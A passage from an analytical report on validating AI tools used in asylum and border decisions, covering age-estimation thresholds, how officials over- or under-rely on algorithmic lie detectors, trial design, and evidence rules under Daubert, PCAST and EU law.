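| No-Data Algorithm | Whether an evaluator applies a rubric consistently | The rubric leads to the true answer |

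## From error rates to decisions about individuals

A border officer could not decide what to do about one person from error rates alone, even if the rates were exact. The officer also has to judge how likely that person is to be an adult, given all the evidence, and how much harm each possible mistake would do.

### How the costs of two mistakes set a threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a person is an adult, C₁ the cost of treating a child as an adult, and C₂ the cost of treating an adult as a child. The expected cost of a decision is the probability that it is wrong multiplied by the cost of that mistake:

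- treating the person as an adult: (1 − *p*) × C₁
- treating the person as a child: *p* × C₂

The first cost is lower when

*p* > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)

If treating a child as an adult is nine times as bad as the opposite mistake, the probability threshold for treating someone as an adult is 90%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%. *Assessing age* (2025), the Home Office's instructions to staff, gives the standard of proof for full age assessments as the "balance of probabilities", which matches the 50% threshold. Officers making the first decision at the border must be much surer, but the instructions don't specify an age or a probability for their test, "significantly over 18".

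Somebody has to judge the ratio of C₁ to C₂, because no experiment can measure how the two harms compare. A child officers treat as an adult may face detention and an asylum interview without a responsible adult present, and Jha notes that the child can challenge the decision only through judicial review. An adult they treat as a child may live or study with children. If an agency published its ratio, others could dispute it. The Helen Bamber Foundation, a charity, implicitly favours a higher ratio than the present one. According to EIN's *Home Office releases asylum age dispute statistics*, it wants the government to bring back the "over 25" threshold that officers used between 2019 and 2021.

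Outcomes give a rough check on the threshold officers actually apply. If officers treated people as adults only when they were at least 90% sure, and that confidence was justified, no more than about 10% of those people would be children. For the second half of 2025, the share later found to be children was already 17%, with hundreds of cases pending. Unless many of those later findings were mistaken, officers were either applying a lower threshold or overconfident.

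### When the answer should be "no conclusion"

Suppose a program estimates an age of 22 or over for 40% of the adults whose ages officers doubt and for 4% of the children. Such an estimate has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of adulthood. To turn this into a probability, an officer needs the share of adults among the people tested. The Home Office's *How many people have their age assessed?* (2026) puts the share of assessed people found to be adults at 43% in the latest year, but it has ranged from 26% to 64% since 2010. The 4% is also uncertain if developers tested the program mainly on children with documents. The table shows the probability that a person with such an estimate is an adult.

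| Children who get an estimate of 22 or over | 26% of those tested are adults | 43% are adults | 64% are adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 88% | 94% | 97% |
| 4% | 78% | 88% | 95% |
| 10% | 58% | 75% | 88% |

Only three of the nine results exceed 90%. An officer who knew how likely each combination was could compare their weighted average with the threshold, because the expected loss depends only on the overall probability. Without good grounds for the weights, the officer can justify only a range from 58% to 97%, which does not settle whether to treat the person as an adult.

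The officer may also be able to refer the person for a fuller assessment. Suppose C₁ is 9, C₂ is 1, and an assessment is always correct but carries a loss of 0.3 on the same scale. Immediately treating the person as an adult then has a lower expected loss than referring him only if 9 × (1 − *p*) is less than 0.3, which requires *p* to be above about 97%. Immediately treating him as a child has a lower expected loss than referring him only if *p* is below 30%. The option to refer therefore raises the threshold for an immediate adult decision from 90% to about 97%. A slow or unreliable assessment would raise it less.

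British officers already have such an option. In 767 (18%) of 4,320 initial decisions between July 2025 and March 2026, they treated the person as a child until a local authority or the National Age Assessment Board had assessed them further. A full local authority assessment can take six to eight weeks on average, and one risk is that an adult spends those weeks among children.

A program needs to be able to return "no conclusion" when a photograph is unusable or the person is unlike those it was tested on. Officers should treat that result as a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the probability unchanged. If they took it as a sign that the person had something to hide, they would be holding the program's failure against that person.

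### Two readings of the same face

Suppose an officer thinks a person looks adult, and a program then classifies the person as adult. Each finding alone has a likelihood ratio of 4, and adulthood and childhood were equally likely beforehand. If the findings are independent among adults and among children, their ratios multiply to 16, and the probability of adulthood is 16/17, or 94%. If the program's result adds no information to what the officer saw, the combined ratio is still 4 and the probability is 80%. A 90% threshold would be met only in the first case.

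The correct calculation is

combined ratio = ratio for the officer's finding × ratio for the program's finding among people about whom the officer reached that finding

Suppose the officer and the program each judge 80% of adults and 20% of children to be adults. If their errors were independent, both would misjudge 4% of the children. If they instead both misjudge 12% of the children and both recognise 68% of the adults, the combined ratio is 68/12, or 5.7, and the probability that the person is an adult is 85%, given even prior odds. The program adds a little evidence, but much less than its own accuracy suggests.

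There is good reason to expect people and age-estimation programs to make some of the same errors. *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated* (Ganel, Sofer and Goodale, 2022) compared 21 programs with 30 students, using 480 photographs of people aged 20 to 80. Both groups tended to judge smiling faces to be older than neutral ones, and the effect was stronger in the programs. *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs* (Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that both people and programs judge young adults to be about four years too old on average. In *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026), one model's estimates for a set of photographs differed by an average of 4.75 years from people's real ages but 4.22 years from how old they looked.

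These results do not show how closely officers and Cognitec's program would agree at the border. The 2022 comparison included no teenagers, and its programs are now old. A bias that affected every face equally would be easy to subtract, but the harmful errors are those that make the same 16-year-old look 23 to both the officer and the program.

Under the Home Office's existing instructions, officers must not decide on appearance and demeanour alone if a person could be anywhere from about 16 to 20. This rule should prevent double counting, because a facial estimate is another reading of appearance and should not count as the additional evidence. The instructions also forbid the second officer to judge from a photograph, which is all the program has, because lighting, exposure and camera quality can change how old someone looks. School records or a consistent account of childhood would be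 more useful additions, because a hard journey would not distort them the way it can distort appearance.

### Whether decisions improve

A tool's *incremental value* is how much better people's decisions are with it than without it. An accurate tool has no incremental value if its output always matches officers' own judgments or if they ignore it, while a less accurate tool can have some if officers use it to correct their mistakes.

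Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) studied how a lie detector affects people's judgements in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*. They asked 986 people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, then trained a language model on the statements. It classified 67% correctly. Another 2,040 people each judged one statement, knowing that half were lies. A correct judgement earned £0.50, and an accusation could cost the writer a bonus.

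The researchers randomly assigned these judges to four groups of 510. One group had no tool, and another always saw its prediction. Judges in the other two could request the prediction for five pence, but one of these groups never received it. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. In the last column, a false accusation counts nine times as much as a missed lie.

| | Lies accused (of 255) | Truthful statements accused (of 255) | Total mistakes | Weighted cost |
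|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges without the tool | 40 | 58 | 273 | 737 |
| Judges who always saw the prediction | 94 | 61 | 222 | 710 |
| Judges who could buy the prediction | 83 | 79 | 251 | 883 |
| Tool alone | 206 | 120 | 169 | 1,129 |
| Accusing nobody | 0 | 0 | 255 | 255 |

Showing everyone the prediction more than doubled the number of lies people caught, with almost no increase in false accusations. Selling it on request also caught more lies but led to 21 more false accusations, an increase barely larger than chance would explain. The tool alone did best when all mistakes counted equally. When a false accusation counted nine times as much as a missed lie, the tool did worst and the best policy was to accuse nobody. Only 63% of the statements it flagged as lies were lies, well below the 90% needed to justify an accusation under that weighting. If one statement in ten were a lie, the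 figure would fall to about 16%.

### Following the machine and overruling it

Judges asked for the prediction in about a third of cases. Those who bought it and saw that it predicted a lie accused the writer 85% of the time, compared with 40% of those who saw the same prediction without asking. Wanting the prediction did not by itself make judges much more suspicious. The researchers blocked some requests, and 28% of the judges who made them accused the writer, compared with 21% of those who had not asked, a difference that was not statistically significant.

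Following the tool was reasonable in this game, because it was more accurate than the judges and both kinds of mistake cost them the same. The same behaviour would be over-reliance in a police interview, where a false accusation may do far more harm. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that people may be drawn to the tool partly because it lets them shift responsibility for an accusation.

People can also trust a good tool too little. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people statements about events such as operations and car accidents, along with predictions from a fictitious program. The program was right 89% of the time for half the participants and 54% of the time for the others. On the accuracy index that the National Research Council used for the polygraph, the better version scored 0.90 alone, but people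 using it scored only 0.76. People using the weaker version scored 0.57 and the program alone scored 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants' answers differed most from the program's when it predicted with high confidence that someone was lying. This may be partly because both used a slider from −50 to +50, so anyone who ignored the program and stayed near the middle would be further from its confident predictions. The scale would not explain the loss of accuracy, but the lack of payment for correct answers might. Participants who thought they could outperform the program also deviated more from its predictions.

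Loconte and colleagues describe an experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere in which people could adjust or overrule a program that was right 69% of the time, and their changes brought its accuracy down to chance. They also cite a review of many studies, which found that people and AI tend to do better together on tasks where people are better than the machine, and worse where the machine is better. Nobody has published a comparison of border officers and Cognitec's program on the same young people, so it is unclear which case applies to estimating age.

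The experiments suggest that how officials receive an output matters as much as its accuracy. An officer who runs the program only after becoming suspicious resembles the judges who bought a prediction, and may follow it closely, while one who sees an estimate in every disputed case may discount it. But the participants were members of the public judging strangers' stories online. Trained officers may be more careful, or may start out much more suspicious than people who accused only 19% of writers when half were lying.

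### What "the human decides" guarantees

The Home Office emphasises that an officer will always make the decision. The officer is responsible for it and can consider the young person's behaviour and account as well as the photograph. However, the officer's judgement may not be independent of the program's estimate or better than it. An officer who always agrees with the program provides no check on its errors, and overruling a good program at random makes the decisions less accurate.

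The Home Office also says that officers will "test their judgement" against the estimate, but its guide does not require them to record that judgement first. Without a record, an officer who was unsure until an estimate of 24 appeared could sincerely remember having thought all along that the person was an adult. The department expects the program to give staff "greater confidence", which would be harmful if the officer and the program were making the same mistake.

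A record of both judgements would show how often officers change their minds, in which direction, and whether the changes are right. It would also help a young person to challenge the decision. Jha notes that the Supreme Court upheld the current policy in 2021 on the basis that people should challenge individual errors rather than the policy as a whole. Such a challenge is much harder if nobody can tell how the estimate affected the decision.

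### A trial of officer and program together

A trial of the program alone cannot measure these effects. To test the combined system, the Home Office could take a standard photograph of everyone whose age officers doubt and have the program produce an estimate hidden from the officers. Each officer would record a decision and a probability that the person is an adult. The officer would then reconsider the case, either with or without seeing the estimate, as randomly assigned, and record a final decision. Both groups need to reconsider because some officers would change their minds even without the estimate.

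Researchers could randomly turn the program on or off for each arrival or for whole weeks at each port. Randomizing by person gives more precise results, but officers who have seen many estimates may begin to judge faces differently even when the program is off. Having the program available may also lead officers to dispute more people's ages, just as more people made accusations when a lie detector was available. Researchers could detect this by randomizing whole weeks and counting every arrival who claimed to be a child, including those whom officers believed.

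Follow-up would have to include people who never contest the decision, as in a trial of the program alone. The Home Office had recorded a later assessment for only 949 of the 1,885 people whom officials first judged to be adults in the second half of 2025, and 57% of the completed assessments found that the person was a child. The other 936 people may include many obvious adults, but also children who did not know how to ask for another assessment. Social workers should assess a random sample of them without seeing the estimate or the officer's decision.

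The cases in which an officer changes a decision are the most informative. Suppose officers see the estimates for a group of 1,200 people and change 100 decisions. They withdraw 70 findings of adulthood, and follow-up shows that 40 of those people were children. They make 30 new findings of adulthood, and 10 of those people were children. If treating a child as an adult counts as nine times as harmful as treating an adult as a child, the withdrawals prevent 360 units of harm and cause 30, while the new findings prevent 20 and cause 90. If changes in the other group, whose estimates officers do not see, did not show the same pattern, the Home Office should let a low estimate stop a finding of adulthood but not let a high estimate justify one.

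A trial of this size is practical. In the second half of 2025, officials judged about 9% of the people they assessed (326 of 3,720) to be adults but later found that they were children. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 9% to 6% would require about 1,200 people in each group, or five months of initial decisions at the recent rate. Assigning whole weeks to each group, rather than individuals, would require more people.

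Results for subgroups would be much less certain. A nationality that made up a tenth of the trial would contribute only 120 people to each group. If officers wrongly treated 11 of those 120 as adults, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 16%. The Home Office would need to run the trial for longer, or recruit more people from small subgroups, before claiming that the program helped everyone. It should report both kinds of mistake by nationality, sex and claimed age, because an improvement for boys from one country could conceal more errors about girls from another.

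Any trial that affects real decisions could send a child to adult accommodation because of a wrong estimate. The Home Office could prevent this by treating anyone whose classification changed to "adult" in the final decision as a child until social workers had assessed them. Officers who knew about this rule might take more risks than they would in normal work, so those running the trial should keep it from them where possible or test its effect in a separate group.

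## What evidence laws and professional standards require before use

No general rule requires an agency to run a trial like this one before relying on a tool. American judges consider whether a method has a known error rate, testing specialists expect evidence for each use of a score, and EU law requires "appropriate" accuracy.

### Daubert and the 2016 forensic science report

The American rules on scientific evidence began with a lie detector. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a court in Washington refused to admit the result of a blood pressure test for deception because scientists had not generally accepted the method. In 1993 the Supreme Court replaced that rule for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a case about whether an anti-nausea drug caused birth defects. It told judges to consider:

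- whether the method is testable and somebody has tested it
- whether researchers have published it and had it peer reviewed
- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards for applying it
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it

A judge weighs these factors together, so they can still admit a method with no measured error rate. *Daubert* applies only to testimony in court. In 1998 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military trials, but federal agencies kept using the polygraph to screen their staff.

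In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) proposed a stricter standard for methods that depend on human judgement, such as comparing fingerprints. Under this standard, researchers ask examiners to compare samples whose origin only the researchers know, for example bullets fired from known guns, and count the mistakes. PCAST considered such "black-box" tests the only way to establish that a subjective method works.

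When PCAST presented its findings on seven forensic methods, it reported clear tests for two, a single properly designed test for another and no tests for three. For the seventh, the issue was the range of cases in which the method is reliable. The *Daubert* standard had not filled these gaps. According to *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence*, there is still no reliable basis for estimating the accuracy of most forensic methods that American courts have admitted.

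PCAST also wanted courts to hear how high an error rate might plausibly be. In one large fingerprint study, examiners wrongly declared a match in about 1 in 600 conclusive comparisons of prints from different people. Allowing for chance, PCAST put the plausible upper limit at 1 in 306.

Some forensic scientists objected that this presents the upper limit of a confidence interval as if it were the error rate. That objection is fair if a court hears only the upper limit, and reporting both figures would fix it. The same scientists also denied that black-box studies are the only way to validate a method. This objection is weaker, because a study without known answers can show that examiners agree but not that they are right. Benjamin Kaminar, writing for an association of Texas prosecutors, complained that PCAST claimed to leave admissibility to the courts but set its own thresholds for it.

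Samples with known answers are hard to obtain for hidden attributes. A laboratory can fire a gun repeatedly, and an agency can record speakers whose upbringing it has verified, but nobody can assemble a group of travellers known to be planning attacks.

### Evidence for each use of a test

Three American professional bodies in education and psychology publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The 2014 edition requires test developers to state each intended interpretation of a score for a specified use and provide evidence for it. The kinds of evidence it describes largely match those on Messick's checklist. Anyone who uses a test in a new way has to justify that use and, if necessary, collect new evidence.

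A supermarket may have good evidence that a facial age-estimation program with a challenge age of 25 stops nearly all 16-year-olds from buying beer. That evidence does not support treating an asylum seeker as an adult on the basis of the program's estimate that he is 19, because the people, photographs, cut-off and consequences are different.

PCAST's rule concerns only accuracy. The *Standards* cover more, but they set no minimum accuracy and carry no penalties of their own. They influence an agency mainly when a contract, regulator or court requires it to follow them.

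### What the EU AI Act bans and what it permits

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some systems and classifies others as *high-risk*, which means their developers and users must meet a list of duties. The table combines the Act's bans with examples from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) and the Commission's web page *Migration, asylum and border control management*.

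| What the system does | Treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| Tells a border guard how credible a traveller's answers are | High-risk |
| Suggests an asylum applicant's region of origin from recorded speech | High-risk |
| Predicts criminal behaviour from gaze or speech at a border | Possibly banned, otherwise possibly high-risk |
| Infers the emotions of employees or pupils from faces or voices | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
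| Infers race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Banned |
| Infers ethnic origin or health from biometric data | High-risk |
| Estimates a person's age from a face at a border | Not high-risk in itself, but possibly so if used to assess a risk the person poses |
| Marks word-for-word differences between an applicant's statements | Exempt from the high-risk duties if it does not judge credibility |

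Lie detectors at the border are legal under the EU AI Act, although the European Commission acknowledges "serious concerns" about the scientific basis of systems that infer emotions or intentions, citing their limited reliability, lack of specificity and failure to generalise. The EU banned emotion recognition at work and in schools partly because employers and teachers have power over the people being assessed. Border guards have at least as much power over asylum applicants, so the same reasoning seems to support a ban at borders too.

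The Commission excludes age estimation from high-risk biometric categorisation because age, unlike ethnic origin, is not sensitive data under EU privacy law. That reason is unrelated to how much harm a wrong estimate does. An age estimate used to test an asylum applicant's account might still count as high-risk under a separate entry for systems that help authorities examine applications. The EU's AI Act does not bind the Home Office, because Britain is outside the EU.

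The Commission's draft is stricter and classifies a credibility indicator as high-risk even when an officer makes the final decision, because officers may rely on the indicator too much. The Commission also warns that a high-risk classification does not make a system lawful. An authority still needs a legal basis under asylum, border and privacy law.

### Accuracy duties and when they begin

The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative, as free of errors as possible, and suited to the people and setting the system is intended for. They must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state that level, along with the metrics used, in the instructions. Stating only that accuracy is "about 85%", as BAMF did for its dialect software DIAS, would be hard to reconcile with these duties.

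But the Act sets no minimum accuracy and does not explain how a developer can show that labels are free of errors when nobody knows the right answers. For most systems on the migration list, the developer checks its own compliance. The Commission expects an outside assessment only if the system also falls under the Act's biometric entries. A lie detector that infers intentions from faces would probably fall under them.

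These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendment is in force. Systems in use before the new date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. BAMF could therefore have used DIAS for 13 years before the duties applied to it.

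The amendment also makes one kind of validation easier. To test whether a dialect program fails more often for Kurds than for Arabs, testers need to record who is Kurdish, which is sensitive data. More developers and users may now process such data to detect bias, if this is strictly necessary and they follow safeguards. Orrick notes that the amendment does not require them to look for bias.

### The EU's asylum rules on age

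The EU's Asylum Procedures Regulation, available on EUR-Lex, has applied since 12 June 2026. Its Article 25 regulates how authorities assess age, whatever technology they use:

1. If there are doubts about whether an applicant is a minor, the authority may order an assessment by qualified professionals from several disciplines, including a psychosocial assessment. They must not rely solely on appearance or behaviour, and must treat documents as genuine unless there is evidence against them.
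2. If doubts remain, the authority may use a medical examination as a last resort, with consent and by the least invasive method.
3. If the result is inconclusive or includes an age range below 18, the authority must assume that the applicant is a minor.

Fernández de Angulo (2026) points out that the rules now cover children who arrive with their families as well as those who arrive alone.

The order in which methods are used matters. Agence Europe's *European Court of Human Rights condemns Belgium* reports that Belgian authorities carried out bone tests on a young woman before a trained officer had interviewed her. The court ruled that such tests should be used only after other methods have failed to settle the doubt. An earlier interview might have made the tests unnecessary and would have shown whether she knew her rights.

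The third step gives young people the benefit of the doubt, but how much depends on the width of the statistical range, which Article 25 doesn't specify. Suppose an examination estimates an applicant's age at 20.5 years, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A range that covers about 68% of people with that result runs from 19 to 22, so the authority would treat him as an adult. If the範囲 covers 95%, it runs from 17.6 to 23.4, and the authority must assume that he is a minor. Two countries could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same scan. Article 25 also lets countries recognise each other's age decisions, so if one country mistakes a child for an adult because it used a narrow range, others could adopt that mistake.

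The Regulation does not require error rates for either step. The Council of the EU's *Age assessment and representation of unaccompanied minors* (2026) acknowledges that no single technique can determine age with absolute precision, but this does not distinguish good methods from bad ones.

### Whether to use a tool when the labels are disputed

Applied to asylum, PCAST's rule would bar any consequential use of a tool until someone had measured its error rates on the people it will be used to assess. Without those rates, an officer cannot tell whether "estimated age 22" is strong evidence of adulthood or almost none, and the agency cannot tell an applicant how likely a mistake is.

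However, the rule may be impossible to satisfy if taken literally, because it concerns people without documents, and anyone whose age a researcher can verify is not quite typical of them. The rule would also leave existing practice in place, which is often unvalidated too, so children would still not be protected from untested methods. AESAC found that nobody had tested the accuracy of British social workers' age interviews, and EU law now makes a similar assessment the first step.

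A more workable version would require error rates for the closest group in which researchers can verify the attribute, a range for how much worse the results might be for everyone else, and the same evidence about the human assessors.

Others would accept a tool as one source among several if it improves on current practice. IND's *CELIA*, a leaflet from the Dutch immigration service, describes an EU-funded project that takes roughly this approach to language analysis. The project aims to combine human and automatic methods, starting with Arabic dialects. Few agencies have checked both their software and their human experts, but this project plans to validate the automatic methods and certify the analysts, who must submit proof for outside review that they know the relevant dialects.

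Comparing two methods also requires less of the labels than measuring either one alone. If the labels are right with probability *r*, and their errors are unrelated to those of both methods, then

apparent difference in accuracy = (2*r* − 1) × true difference in accuracy

With labels that are 85% accurate, a program that is ten percentage points more accurate than officers will appear seven points more accurate. The labels shrink the gap without reversing it, though they could reverse it if the program had learned to repeat the labels' errors.

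A program that improves on current practice may still not be good enough. If officers wrongly treat 20% of children as adults, a program that reduces this to 15% still harms many children. Its mistakes may also be more consistent. A boy whom one officer misjudges may meet a more careful officer the next day, but a program that classifies him as an adult will probably do so at every port.

The strictest position is that some attributes are too poorly defined for any tool that infers them to be used. If officials cannot agree on what "mal-intent" or "credibility" means, more data will not validate the tool, because any accuracy figure depends on whose definition the labels follow. A vague target also lets an agency change its account of what the tool detects when auditors ask for evidence, as happened with the airport programme SPOT.

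Banning software that judges credibility would still leave officials to make the same vague judgement, since many asylum claims rest on little except the applicant's account. It may be better to give the software a narrower task, such as marking where two statements differ. The officer can check the result and ask the applicant to explain the differences.

This position also covers fewer tools than its supporters might want. *EFF Joins 60+ Groups Urging the UK to Halt Face Estimation* (Collings, 2026) describes a June 2026 letter to the British government about facial age estimation from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Human Rights Watch and dozens of other groups. Age is well defined, so the case for halting that program has to depend on its errors, the harm they do or the lack of evidence about them.

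### Who has to prove what

Disputes about the burden of proof often confuse whether the tool works with whether this applicant is an adult. Under Rule 702 in US federal courts, the side that offers an expert must show that the expert's method is more likely than not to be reliable. The AI Act likewise requires developers to demonstrate compliance. Both put the burden on the party that can meet it, since an agency can test a program on thousands of people, while an applicant knows only his own result.

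EU asylum law divides the burden of establishing the facts between the applicant and the authority, and gives the applicant the benefit of the doubt. In *The Use of AI Tools in Asylum Procedures*, Liontou worries that AI could undermine both principles. An applicant with no documents may have to disprove a percentage generated by a program. If the authority has not shown that the program works for people like him, the percentage should not count against him, however little evidence he has.

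Refusing an examination can also shift the burden of proof to the applicant. In the European Migration Network's *Member States' practices regarding age assessment of third country nationals* (2026), Poland quotes a national rule under which a foreigner who claims to be a minor but does not consent to a medical examination counts as an adult. Under Article 25, refusal can create at most a presumption of adulthood that the applicant can rebut. Even a rebuttable presumption may give refusal too much weight. If 30% of adults and 20% of children refused, a refusal would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and would raise a 50% probability of adulthood to only 60%.

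### What the affected person should be told

EU law requires some disclosure. Before a medical age examination, authorities must explain the method, the possible consequences and the effect of refusing, in a language the young person understands. All documents about the examination go into the file, and the applicant's lawyer can see the information behind the decision, subject to exceptions such as national security. Under the AI Act, authorities must also tell people when they use a high-risk AI system, and those people have a right to an explanation of its role in the decision. However, authorities register migration systems in a non-public part of the EU database.

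To challenge a program's result, applicants need more than an explanation of its role. Liontou notes that they may lack the technical knowledge to contest an automated system, and an expert working for them needs material to examine. The agency should hand over the photograph or recording, the exact output, the software version and the cut-off. It should also provide error rates for the tested group most similar to the applicant and explain how the testers knew the right answers. The file should include the officer's judgement before seeing the output. Developers may object that disclosure would help people cheat. This objection is stronger for lie detectors and dialect tests than for facial age estimation, because knowing a program's error rate does not help anyone change how old their face looks. For lie detectors and dialect tests, an agency could withhold the particular cues and still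 publish the accuracy.

### Results that should end deployment

Under the AI Act, an authority must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act doesn't specify an error rate that requires suspension, so the authority should choose its own before launch.

Suppose an agency decides that a program may classify no more than 2% of children as adults. Following PCAST, it could require the upper 95% confidence limit for that error rate to be below 2%. The program would meet this requirement if it made no errors on 149 children of known age, or one error on 236. Applying the rule separately to each large nationality could reveal a dangerous error rate in one group even if the average were good. The agency should stop using the program for any group for which it fails the test, and for everyone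 if officers cannot reliably establish who belongs to that group.

The agency should also stop using the program if it doesn't improve decisions, even if it is accurate. If officers who see the estimates do no better than officers who don't, the program adds cost and false confidence. After a change of software version or camera, the agency should at least suspend use until it has repeated the test, because the old error rates no longer apply.

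Laws and standards also need a rule for missing evaluation results. If BAMF's permission to use DIAS had expired in 2018, when the agency expected its first results, it would have had to produce that evidence or stop using DIAS.
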